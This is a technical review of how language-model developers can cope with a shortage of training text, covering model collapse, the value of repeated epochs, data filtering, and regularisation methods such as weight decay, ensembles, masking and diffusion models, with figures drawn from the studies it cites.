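This can happen even if models learn perfectly. Suppose that one document in a corpus of a million mentions an obscure fact. A model trained on the corpus will mention it in one document in a million on average. If the model writes a million new documents, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. A new model trained only on those documents cannot recover it. If this continues for ten generations, the chance that the fact has disappeared rises to 84 per cent.

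Real models also have consistent biases. Suppose each generation uses an unusual writing style 10 per cent less often than it appears in the training text. After ten generations, the style will be about 35 per cent as common as in the original corpus, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35.

Both calculations assume that each model's output replaces all the earlier text. A developer can instead keep the human corpus and add each model's output to it. The table compares the two cases when every generation adds a million documents.

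| After ten generations | Synthetic text replaces older text | Synthetic text accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the obscure fact has disappeared | 84 per cent | 0 |
| Frequency of the unusual style, compared with the original | 35 per cent | 81 per cent |

The fact can't disappear from an accumulating corpus because the original document is still there. The unusual style declines slowly because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. The first batch makes up half of the corpus once added and lowers the style's frequency by 5 per cent, while the tenth makes up one eleventh and lowers it by less than 1 per cent.

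Experiments support this distinction. Villalobos and colleagues cite four studies as evidence that mixing human and synthetic text reduces the damage, including an early version of Shumailov and colleagues' own work. In another of the four, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the original data and added synthetic data to it. Accumulating data this way is also much closer to what developers do. They have archives of older web pages, and both the K2 Team and Arcee combined synthetic text with text from other sources. A developer who keeps good human text is therefore unlikely to encounter the extreme form of model collapse.

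Synthetic text can avoid causing collapse and still be less useful than new human text. Villalobos and colleagues also cite studies in which repeated training on synthetic data brought diminishing gains or made models worse, and others in which models trained on it improved more slowly with scale. Patel and Han know of no particular reason synthetic data would fail, but they didn't test it. They consider its value a crucial open question because the supply of human text is nearly fixed and filtering can improve that text only so far.

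Old archives don't cover recent events and discoveries, so developers need new pages for those. The AI Downside cites a Pew Research Center finding that AI seems to have helped write over a third of the pages published online since ChatGPT came out. Developers can still use these pages, but they have to work out which ones contain something new and which only repeat what an earlier model had learned.

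## How much is a repeated token worth?

A developer who runs short of new text can train on the old text again. Researchers call each full pass an epoch, so R epochs over U unique tokens give D = R × U training tokens. The forecast of when text will run out assumed that repetition could make a dataset worth up to five times its size. Experiments since then suggest that a second epoch is worth nearly as much as new text. The value of later epochs falls at a rate that depends on the model, the amount of text and the training recipe.

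### The four-epoch rule

The usual rule of thumb comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023. They trained more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. In one set of runs, they kept model size and total training tokens fixed but repeated a smaller set of unique text more often. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens finished with a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion unique tokens. Scores on 19 language tasks also did not differ significantly up to about four epochs.

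To describe these results, Muennighoff and colleagues kept Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula but replaced the number of training tokens with a smaller number, the effective data:

effective data = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−(R − 1) / 15))

The 15 is a fitted constant, and it makes each repeat worth about 6 per cent less than the one before. The table shows the effect for a corpus of any size.

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique text | Value of the last epoch, compared with new text |
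|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 65% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 38% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 8% |

However long the run, the effective data never exceeds 16 times the unique text.

*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) describes two other studies from the same period with more pessimistic results. Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that repeating a small part of the training set many times made models worse, and Xue and colleagues (2023) found that repetition hurt larger models more. The effective-data formula can't describe either result, because it allows an extra epoch to be worthless but not harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues did see harm in their own 44-epoch runs, where the loss started rising partway through training and ended much higher than the formula predicted. They deliberately left this effect out of the formula, since a developer can stop a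 run before the loss rises.

### A formula that allows for harm

Lovelace and colleagues instead counted every repeated token in full and added a penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + P × (R − 1) × N / U

The last term grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text grows, because large models memorise small corpora most easily. For models of 15 million to a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs, P was about 0.023. Among runs with repeated text, the new formula explained 95 per cent of the variation in loss, while the effective-data formula explained 58 per cent.

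The two groups gave opposite advice on how to use extra compute when the amount of text is fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing epochs faster than parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommended larger models and, beyond some budget, fewer epochs.

The simple penalty above gives little reason to prefer a larger model trained for fewer epochs over a smaller one trained for more. With C = 6ND and a fixed corpus, R × N always equals C / (6U). The penalty depends on (R − 1) × N, which is R × N minus N, so it is almost the same for both models. A more detailed version of the formula favors larger models much more strongly, because the penalty grows faster with repetition, as (R − 1)^1.68, than with model size, as N^1.35.

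Lovelace and colleagues tested each formula by training the configuration it predicted would be best. The table shows the results for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

| Formula used to choose the model | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla formula, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Effective-data formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
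| Formula with an overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

They also found that the earlier advice depended on the formula's basic constants, which Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' runs instead of fitting to their own. These constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation among the team's single-epoch runs, which involved no repetition, while refitted constants explained 99 per cent. With the refitted constants, the effective-data formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

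One result still seems to support the original advice, though it may have little to do with repetition. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations, Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 6.3-billion-parameter model for 9.7 epochs and an 8.7-billion-parameter model for 7.1. The smaller model had the lower loss, 2.359 against 2.376. But under the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the Muennighoff team's data, its loss would have been about 0.005 lower than the larger model's even if all the text had been new.

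### Three ways for a run to hit a limit

Qin and colleagues kept the idea of effective data but let its upper limit depend on the model and the corpus. They found that repetition adds less when the model is larger or there is more unique text per parameter. For a 30-million-parameter model with 20 unique tokens per parameter, their fitted constants imply that unlimited repetition is worth at most about 14 times the corpus in new text. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the limit is about four times the corpus for a 600-million-parameter model and about twice the corpus for a 3-billion-parameter model.

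A training run on a fixed corpus is compute-bound if more epochs would still lower its loss. It is data-bound if further repetition no longer helps and only new text would. It is model-bound if even unlimited new text would barely lower the loss and the model needs more parameters. The compute-bound range shrinks as models grow, because repetition stops helping sooner.

Qin and colleagues conclude that four epochs is right only for models of about 3 billion parameters trained on a roughly compute-optimal amount of text, and that larger models should use fewer. However, 3 billion parameters is five times the size of their largest model, and their formula, like the original effective-data formula, cannot represent harm from repetition.

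### The value and the cost of repetition

Much of the confusion comes from comparing runs that repeat data against different baselines. Chai and Xiong distinguish two comparisons for a run of R epochs over U unique tokens.

The first is with a single epoch on the same U tokens. It shows what a developer with no other text gains by continuing to train. To put this gain in tokens, they find how much new text would have given the same loss in one epoch, and calculate:

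value of a repeated token = (equivalent new tokens − U) / (D − U)

For example, a 59-million-parameter model trained for two epochs on 25 billion tokens reached the loss estimated for 46.2 billion new tokens. The second epoch therefore lowered the loss as much as 21.2 billion new tokens would have, which makes each repeated token worth about 0.85 new ones. This value is imprecise because more data hardly lowers the loss of such a small model at this point. An error of 0.002 in the loss could put the value anywhere from 0.63 to 1.12.

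The second comparison is with one epoch on D new tokens, which takes the same compute. The difference in loss measures how much worse the model does when trained on repeated text instead of new text.

The experiments used five models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter and up to 16 epochs. Seeing a token a second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new token on average. With eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth an average of about 0.65 of a new token at 300 training tokens per parameter, but zero or less at five.

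The cost depended almost entirely on one quantity:

z = (R − 1) × N / U

This is the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, the same combination as in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. N includes the embeddings here. The fitted cost, in bits per byte of text, was:

excess loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07

Chai and Xiong also estimated how many epochs it takes for the average value of the repeated tokens to fall to one half:

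half-value epoch count ≈ 2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

The table assumes a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and ignores the small difference that embeddings make. It shows the effect of filling those 20 billion tokens with different amounts of repeated text.

| Epochs | Unique tokens | z | Excess loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 billion | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 5 billion | 0.6 | 0.012 |
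| 8 | 2.5 billion | 2.8 | 0.061 |
| 16 | 1.25 billion | 12 | 0.290 |

Going from four epochs to 16 makes the penalty for repeating data about 25 times larger. The half-value epoch count, at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as new ones, is 2.7 × 20^0.24, or about 5.5. At that point, a run of 20 billion tokens has 3.6 billion unique tokens, and the 16.4 billion repeated ones are worth about 8.2 billion new ones, so the run is equivalent to training on about 11.8 billion new tokens.

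The earlier effective-data formula assigns repeated tokens a much higher value. With its constant of 15, their average value doesn't fall to one half until about 25 epochs.

The formulas agree much better at four epochs. Chai and Xiong's excess loss of 0.012 bits per byte is about 0.03 nats per token, if a token is about four bytes long. Lovelace and colleagues' simple penalty gives about 0.014 nats per token for the same z. Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model, with almost exactly this z, had an excess loss of about 0.012 nats per token. Chai and Xiong's figure may be higher because they trained without weight decay, a standard way to discourage overfitting.

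At 20 training tokens per parameter, four epochs give a z of 0.6 whatever the model's size. If the formula holds for large models, a compute-optimal run of any size can use a quarter as much unique text with only this small penalty. Since the best number of tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute, four epochs would let a developer use 16 times as much compute on the same corpus. If compute grows fourfold a year, that is two years of growth. The forecast for when text will run out already includes a gain of this kind, so these two years should not be added to it.

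The studies disagree more about over-trained models. Chai and Xiong find that repeated tokens keep their value longer when there are more training tokens per parameter, while Qin and colleagues find the opposite. Chai and Xiong's method is more direct, because they read the value of a repeat from measured single-epoch runs. Qin and colleagues infer it from a fitted formula, where small errors in the loss can greatly change the answer. But the training recipes also differed (Qin and colleagues tuned weight decay), so the difference in method may not fully explain the disagreement.

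If Meta had only a quarter of Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens and repeated them four times, the model's loss would rise by less than 0.001 nats per token under Chai and Xiong's formula. Qin and colleagues' constants imply that the repeats together would be worth only about 1.4 trillion new tokens. Even then, the loss would rise by only about 0.015 under the refitted Chinchilla formula, less than half the reduction from doubling the model's parameters. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the experiments, but they suggest that a shortage of new text would do little harm to small over-trained models.

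### Do larger models need fewer epochs?

Whether larger models should repeat text less depends on whether they are given more text. Chai and Xiong show this in three experiments that vary model size, each holding a different factor constant.

In the first experiment, every model trained on the same billion unique tokens of web text. With the number of unique tokens, U, fixed, z grows in proportion to model size, so repetition should hurt larger models sooner. The results fit this prediction. Losses in the table are in bits per byte.

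| Parameters | Epochs at the lowest loss | Loss after 1 epoch | Lowest measured loss | Loss after 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 15.3 | 1.106 | 1.015 | 1.019 |
| 252 million | 7.9 | 1.084 | 0.999 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 5.8 | 1.095 | 0.993 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 4.1 | 1.070 | 0.979 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.054 | 0.964 | 1.550 |

In the second experiment, the amount of unique text grew with model size, at 2.5 tokens per parameter. For a given number of epochs, z then stays almost constant across model sizes. The best number of epochs also stayed almost constant, between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text for models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

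The third experiment fixed the training budget at 20 tokens per parameter and filled half of it with text repeated eight times. This hurt larger models slightly less. On web text, it raised loss by 0.032 bits per byte at 45 million parameters and by 0.022 at 1.2 billion. Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, so z, which includes them, falls slightly as models grow.

The same reasoning explains the earlier disagreement. Xue and colleagues kept the corpus fixed while increasing model size, so z rose. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small subset many times, which made z very large for that subset. Muennighoff and colleagues' four-epoch runs had a z of only about 0.6. A developer who gives a larger model proportionally more text has no reason to use fewer epochs.

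The best number of epochs varies between studies. Muennighoff and colleagues found that 59 epochs gave the lowest loss for a 146-million-parameter model with 100 million unique tokens. Chai and Xiong's 127-million-parameter model had ten times as much text and did best at about 15 epochs. Their formula predicts the reverse, that less text should mean fewer epochs, so differences in training recipe must matter a lot.

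The spacing of repeats and the type of text matter too. When Chai and Xiong repeated each small block of text several times in a row, instead of returning to it once per epoch, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Reordering the blocks within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01. Code, which is more predictable than prose, lost value faster when repeated. After 16 epochs, the loss of a 59-million-parameter model trained on code was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while a model trained on books was still at its lowest loss.

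### Does a fixed corpus limit the useful size of a model?

If repetition becomes harmful sooner in larger models, adding parameters to a model with a fixed corpus might eventually stop helping. Chai and Xiong looked for this point by combining their cost formula with a loss formula fitted to their single-epoch runs. At first, the best way to use extra compute was to increase model size and epochs together, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. The predicted loss then reached a minimum near the half-value epoch count. The minimum was at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens, and at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs for a billion. Beyond these points, more compute raised the predicted loss however they divided it between model size and epochs. They conclude that a fixed corpus limits both how large a model and how many epochs are useful.

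The limit on epochs has good support, but the limit on size is much less certain. These predictions cover only models of up to 361 million parameters with at least five training tokens per parameter. In the table above, the model with the lowest loss has 2 billion parameters, almost seven times the supposed maximum, and was trained for four epochs on the same billion unique tokens. It fell outside the range of the predictions because it had only two training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong acknowledge that larger models in this range could bring further gains.

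Lovelace and colleagues' tests suggest that useful model size does have a limit, but that for 500 million unique tokens it may be a few billion parameters, more than ten times Chai and Xiong's estimate. On that corpus, a 2.2-billion-parameter model did better than smaller models trained for longer. A 5-billion-parameter model trained for two epochs did slightly worse than the 2.2-billion-parameter model, with a perplexity of 18.2 instead of 17.7, despite using 50 per cent more compute. Stronger weight decay also changes the limit.

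Extra parameters can make up for some missing text, but only inefficiently. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model trained for one epoch on 4 billion unique tokens had a loss of 0.955. A 2-billion-parameter model with 1 billion unique tokens never got below 0.964, although its best run used twice as much compute.

All these models are dense and tiny by current standards. Mixtures of experts may need new text more than dense models do. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixtures of experts overfit faster than dense models and lose their advantage as repetition increases. Its results cover web pages, academic papers, code and encyclopedia articles.

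### Filter hard and repeat, or keep more text?

Stricter filtering leaves less data, so a long training run has to repeat it more often. Whether stricter filtering is worthwhile depends on the compute budget.

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter training data at all. They sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The strictest kept 2.1 per cent of the text, and another, modelled on the RefinedWeb dataset, kept 13 per cent. They trained models of different sizes on each version, sometimes for hundreds of epochs, and measured the models' loss on three cleaner collections of text.

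The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, though only for models with at least 330 million parameters. A 15-million-parameter model trained on it showed no sign of ever matching the results from filtered text. Like Patel and Han, Mohri and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater capacity of large models. They also added documents with the words in random order. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the scrambled text, perhaps because it could still learn which words tend to occur together.

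The larger the collection, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text. A billion-parameter model needed about one epoch of unfiltered text to surpass the best RefinedWeb result when the collection had 670 million tokens, but about ten epochs when it had 10 billion. Extrapolating this trend, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection would outperform training on the filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current pretraining runs.

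The exact number is very uncertain because the full collection is 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested. One of the two calculations assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, which at 10³⁰ operations means about 10 quadrillion tokens, or about 42 epochs of the whole collection. The other assumes four epochs, which with the same compute would require a model with about 170 trillion parameters. For now, the result supports loosening filters as compute grows, but not removing them.

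*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German text, suggests the opposite. It compares models trained repeatedly on a small, information-rich selection with models trained on random new text. It reports that the repeated selection kept a clear lead on benchmarks well beyond four epochs, and that the larger model gained more from it. This need not contradict Mohri and colleagues, who continued until further training on the filtered text stopped helping. They also measured loss instead of benchmark scores, and they cite earlier work in which a quality filter improved benchmark scores without improving the loss on high-quality text.

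A moderate filter is probably the best choice for most developers. In the experiments in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, training once on all the unfiltered text worked better than repeating a strictly filtered part of it, but a moderate filter was likely to be better than either.

### Scarce text in a larger mixture

Often only one kind of text is scarce. A developer may have plenty of English but little Swahili, or plenty of web pages but little advanced mathematics. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a limited amount of target text with general text that never repeated, and measured the loss on the target text.

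The best number of repeats for the scarce data was often 15 to 20, far more than the four-epoch rule allows. The general text keeps supplying new material, which seems to stop the model from overfitting to the scarce data. If a developer has 100 million tokens of German and plans a run of 10 billion tokens, repeating the German 15 times takes up 1.5 billion tokens, or 15 per cent of the run.

These results don't mean that repetition is better than new text. When Chai and Xiong replaced part of an ordinary training set with repeated text, none of the combinations clearly improved on all-new text. Repeating German 15 times makes sense because the aim is a model that is good at German and there is no more German to add.

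Larger models overfitted to the scarce text sooner but still reached a lower loss on it than smaller models did. Sedova and colleagues also varied how strictly they selected high-quality text. Selecting the top 5 per cent worked best in short runs, but after about 5 billion training tokens, selecting the top 10 per cent worked better. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 for the top 10 per cent, compared with 2.80 for the top 1 per cent, where the text had repeated far more often.

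To choose the mixture in advance, the researchers fitted a formula in which only the scarce text loses value when repeated. It is a rough guide, but it works better than a formula that treats repeats as new text. In the median case, a run with the best mixture at every point could have reached the same loss with 26 per cent fewer tokens than a run that followed the fitted formula, and 88 per cent fewer than a run that followed the formula that ignores repetition.

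## Can more compute make up for missing data?

With an ordinary training recipe and a fixed corpus, extra epochs and parameters eventually make a model worse. A developer with spare compute can change the recipe instead. In experiments, mostly on corpora of 100 million to a few billion tokens, the best recipes match the results of the ordinary one trained on two to four times as much text.

### Much stronger weight decay

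Weight decay shrinks every parameter towards zero at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if updates from the training text keep counteracting the shrinkage. This makes it harder for a model to memorise details that occur in only a few passages. Developers usually set weight decay to 0.1, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. At a learning rate of 0.001, this takes 0.01 per cent off each parameter per step.

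In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues looked for the best way to train a model when text is scarce but compute is not. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. A compute-optimal model for that much text would have about 10 million parameters. With ordinary weight decay, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter model, even when each was trained for its best number of epochs.

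They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2 for the two largest, about 30 times the usual value. With these settings, the loss fell steadily as models grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the parameters halves the gap between the loss and 3.43, whereas in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula it reduces the part of the loss that depends on model size by only about a fifth.

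The loss of 3.43 is the limit that an infinitely large model would approach. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by this limit because a developer with unlimited compute could get as close to it as they liked. The ordinary recipe never got below 3.75, and they estimate that it would need 2.29 times as much text to reach 3.43. The limit is an extrapolation from four model sizes, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model they trained matches the ordinary recipe given 2.09 times as much text.

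Lovelace and colleagues found a similar benefit from stronger weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the coefficient of their overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent, so a model could repeat its text about three times as often for the same harm. But stronger weight decay also raised the loss of every run that used the text only once, so it helps only when a developer has enough compute to repeat the text many times. For 250 million unique tokens, they predicted it would start to help at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best configuration with strong weight decay reached a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the ordinary setting.

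### Training several models and averaging them

Kim and colleagues got a larger gain from ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting parameters and with the text in a different order. To predict a token, the ensemble averages the models' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one.

One theory is that this helps because text often contains several clues to the same prediction. A single model tends to learn only one of them, while separately trained models learn different ones.

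Averaging the predictions of three 300-million-parameter models gave a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size. The best settings for each of the three were about twice as many epochs and half the weight decay of a model meant to work alone, because some overfitting in each model does less harm once the predictions are averaged. The table shows the results for 200 million tokens.

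| Recipe | Best or limiting loss | Text the ordinary recipe would need to match the limit | The same, for the best model actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 times | 2.09 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The best ensemble had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model trained for twice as many epochs as the single model, raising the data savings from a factor of 2.09 to 3.75 took ten times the compute. The savings were about the same on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens.

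A five-member ensemble also takes five times as much compute to run as a single member, but distillation can remove most of this extra compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original corpus. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best 300-million-parameter model trained normally. Even distilling a single 300-million-parameter model into a new one of the same size produced a better model. Including the original text in the mixture probably matters here, as it does in preventing model collapse.

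Another experiment tested ensembles on mathematics, starting from Llama 3.2 3B, a model that Meta had already pretrained. An ensemble of eight copies, trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6 per cent on three benchmarks. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 per cent. However, that model used another group's settings, and a smaller batch alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 per cent. A better-tuned run on the full corpus might well have beaten the ensemble.

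*NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026), a benchmark with 100 million training tokens and no limit on compute, shows a still larger reduction in the data needed. An ensemble with 18 billion parameters in total matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens. The benchmark ranks methods by their loss on a validation set, so some of this tenfold reduction may be specific to that text.

### Hiding part of the text

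Another way to discourage memorisation is to hide some of the words in the training text. A model trained on the same page many times may use one rare name to reproduce the text that follows. If the name is hidden, the model has to use patterns that also help with other texts.

Xu, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Their method, masked-input regularisation, replaces a random share of the input tokens with a blank and minimises:

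total loss = loss on the original text + λ × loss on the masked text

The constant λ sets the weight of the masked-text term. The model predicts the next token from left to right in both terms, so once trained it works like any other left-to-right model. Each training step needs a second pass through the model, which roughly doubles the compute.

The models had 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 100 million tokens, with strong weight decay in every run. Masking lowered the loss at every size and with each of five random seeds, by 0.006 for the smallest model and about 0.03 for the two largest. It also helped on computer code. On yes-or-no reading questions, the largest model's score rose from 45 to 55 per cent, but this is weak evidence because guessing would score 50.

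Using further runs on 200 million to 400 million tokens, Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. This estimate compares the limits for infinitely large models, which they extrapolated with a different formula for each recipe. The gain looks smaller in the models they trained. On their curve for very large models without masking, a fall of 0.03 at 100 million tokens is equivalent to adding only about 8 per cent more text.

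### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models use masking as their main training task. For each passage, the training program hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. To write text, the model starts from blanks and fills them in over several steps. An ordinary, or autoregressive, language model predicts each token only from those before it, so it repeats the same prediction task every time it sees a passage, while a diffusion model gets a new task because different tokens are hidden.

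Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared diffusion and autoregressive models in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*. They trained 100 models of each type, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and still showed no overfitting. In a single compute-optimal epoch, however, the diffusion model did far worse, with a loss of 10.65 compared with 7.07 for the autoregressive model.

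According to a fitted scaling law, the compute at which diffusion models overtake autoregressive ones grows as U^2.17, where U is the number of unique tokens. For 100 million tokens, this is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. For a corpus the size of Llama 3's, the formula gives about 8 × 10³⁰, far beyond any current training run.

That extrapolation may be too pessimistic. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* that a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model overtook a matched autoregressive one on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, within a budget of about 1.5 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is at most 1.5 × 10²² operations, whereas the formula predicts a crossover near 10²⁴. We should expect some difference, because the two groups used different text and Ni and colleagues compared models of only one size.

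A more serious problem is that the autoregressive models had poor settings for this kind of training. Prabhudesai and colleagues took their settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, from Muennighoff and colleagues' earlier study and, as Huang and colleagues point out, did not tune them for each run. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with both ordinary and strong weight decay. The table gives the losses for models with 257 million parameters.

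| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0.1) | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both models, but it helped the autoregressive model much more and removed the diffusion model's advantage. The diffusion model's reported loss was then 0.06 higher, but this doesn't show that diffusion is worse, because the reported loss is only an upper limit on its true loss. The two models' results were also close at 140 million and 664 million parameters.

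*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, attributing most of diffusion models' data efficiency to the random removal of tokens. It finds that autoregressive models do as well as diffusion models or better when trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Ni and colleagues disagree, reporting that noise in the inputs or parameters helps autoregressive models but doesn't close the gap with diffusion models. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that masking didn't help their autoregressive models, but they kept the ordinary weight decay and didn't train on the unmasked text as well.

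Xu and colleagues' experiment is the most direct test because it varies weight decay for both types of model. It suggests that diffusion models mainly help by preventing a problem that good settings also prevent. The corpus was small, though, so diffusion models could still show a real advantage in much longer runs.

### Sparse models

In sparse training, a large share of a model's parameters are zero at any moment. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a version that regularly removes the smallest parameters and activates others at random. Over a run, training therefore updates more parameters than the model uses at once.

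Researchers trained 500 models on 520 million to 2.6 billion unique tokens, for up to 16 epochs, and adapted Muennighoff and colleagues' effective-data formula to the results. The constant that determines how slowly repeated data loses value rose from 4.4 for dense models to 6.9 for models with half their parameters at zero. With these constants, 16 epochs are equivalent to one pass over 5.3 times as much unique text for a dense model and 7.1 times as much for a half-sparse one, a gain of about a third.

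Wu and colleagues also estimate that for 1.3 billion unique tokens, a model with about 60 per cent of its parameters set to zero could match the best dense model with an eighth of the training compute. This assumes that chips skip every multiplication by zero, which current chips do poorly. On a chip that skipped none, the sparse model would need about a third of the dense model's compute. The group used consistent settings across models instead of the best ones for each, so stronger weight decay might give dense models some of the same benefit.

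Mixtures of experts are sparse in a different way, and repetition hurts them more. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues compared them with dense models that had the same number of active parameters, from 80 million to a billion. Repetition began to hurt the smallest mixtures at four epochs, compared with eight for the dense models, and by 32 epochs the mixtures did worse. The damage depended on the total number of parameters. The two kinds of sparsity have opposite effects, perhaps because a mixture of experts can use its inactive parameters to memorise text, whereas the zeros in Wu and colleagues' models store nothing.

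Jha and colleagues also found that the router's assignment of tokens to experts stabilizes early, so each expert is trained repeatedly on the same small part of the corpus. Dropout and random masking of the experts' outputs reduced overfitting enough for the mixtures to beat dense models again, even beyond 64 epochs. No method matched training on all-new text. Weight decay made no measurable difference, but they tried values only up to 0.4, half the smallest optimal value that Kim and colleagues found.

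### Latent feedback

Huang and colleagues propose doing more computation on each token instead of training for more epochs. An ordinary model uses its last layer's output for a token only to predict the next token. With latent feedback, the model also adds a transformed copy of that output to the next token's input, so the computation for each token can build on the finished computation for the one before.

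Training on tokens one by one would be very slow, so in 85 per cent of updates the model processes the whole passage twice, first without feedback and then with each token's state passed on to the next. Only the second pass produces a gradient, so training takes about 20 to 27 per cent more compute per token. Generating a token takes about as much compute as in an ordinary model.

Huang and colleagues tuned both designs at 60 million to 778 million parameters. In each row of the next table, latent feedback used as much compute as two epochs of ordinary training. The ordinary model needed up to 3.8 epochs on the same unique text to reach the same loss, as the last row shows.

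| Unique tokens per parameter | Compute saved by latent feedback |
|---|---|
| 12.5 | −8% |
| 100 | 15% to 18% |
| 400 | 44% to 48% |

Latent feedback saves the most when the model has plenty of text per parameter, and is least efficient when text is scarcest. It acts like a slight increase in parameter count, which helps when the model is too small for its data. This also explains the reported savings of up to 47 per cent in unique text. An over-trained model gains little from more text, so a small increase in capacity can improve it as much as a great deal of extra text would. If the developer can choose the model's size, a larger ordinary model with the same training compute does slightly better. Latent feedback is therefore useful for models whose size is capped, like Llama 3 8B, but it is a poor solution to a shortage of text.

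### Do larger models use text more efficiently?

Larger models learn more from the same data if weight decay rises with model size. When Kim and colleagues raised it this way, their larger models reached a lower loss on the same 200 million tokens. With ordinary weight decay, the largest model did worse than a smaller one. Some of the apparent limit on useful model size therefore came from how the models were trained.

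But adding parameters can make up for only a limited amount of missing text. By Kim and colleagues' formula, the 1.4-billion-parameter model is within 0.04 of the loss that an infinitely large model would reach. Their fits for larger corpora imply that doubling the text would lower this limit by more than 0.2. Ensembles use additional parameters better than a single large model does, but their loss also has a lower limit.

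Large, well-regularised models make better use of a small corpus, but they also gain more from new text. Xu and colleagues found that the difference in loss between training on 100 million and 400 million unique tokens grew with model size, even with strong weight decay, as Videau and colleagues' coupled formula predicts.

### What the saved text costs

The next table compares the training compute with the compute used for one epoch on the same corpus at 20 tokens per parameter. The last column shows how long compute would take to grow that much if it quadrupled every year.

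| Method | Unique tokens | Compute, relative to one compute-optimal epoch | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four epochs with the ordinary recipe | any | 16 times | 2 |
| Strong weight decay starts to help | 250 million to 500 million | 130 to 170 times | 3.5 |
| Kim and colleagues' 1.4-billion-parameter model | 200 million | 1,100 times | 5 |
| Their ensemble of five | 200 million | 11,000 times | 7 |
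| Diffusion overtakes autoregressive models with ordinary weight decay | 100 million | 16,000 times | 7 |

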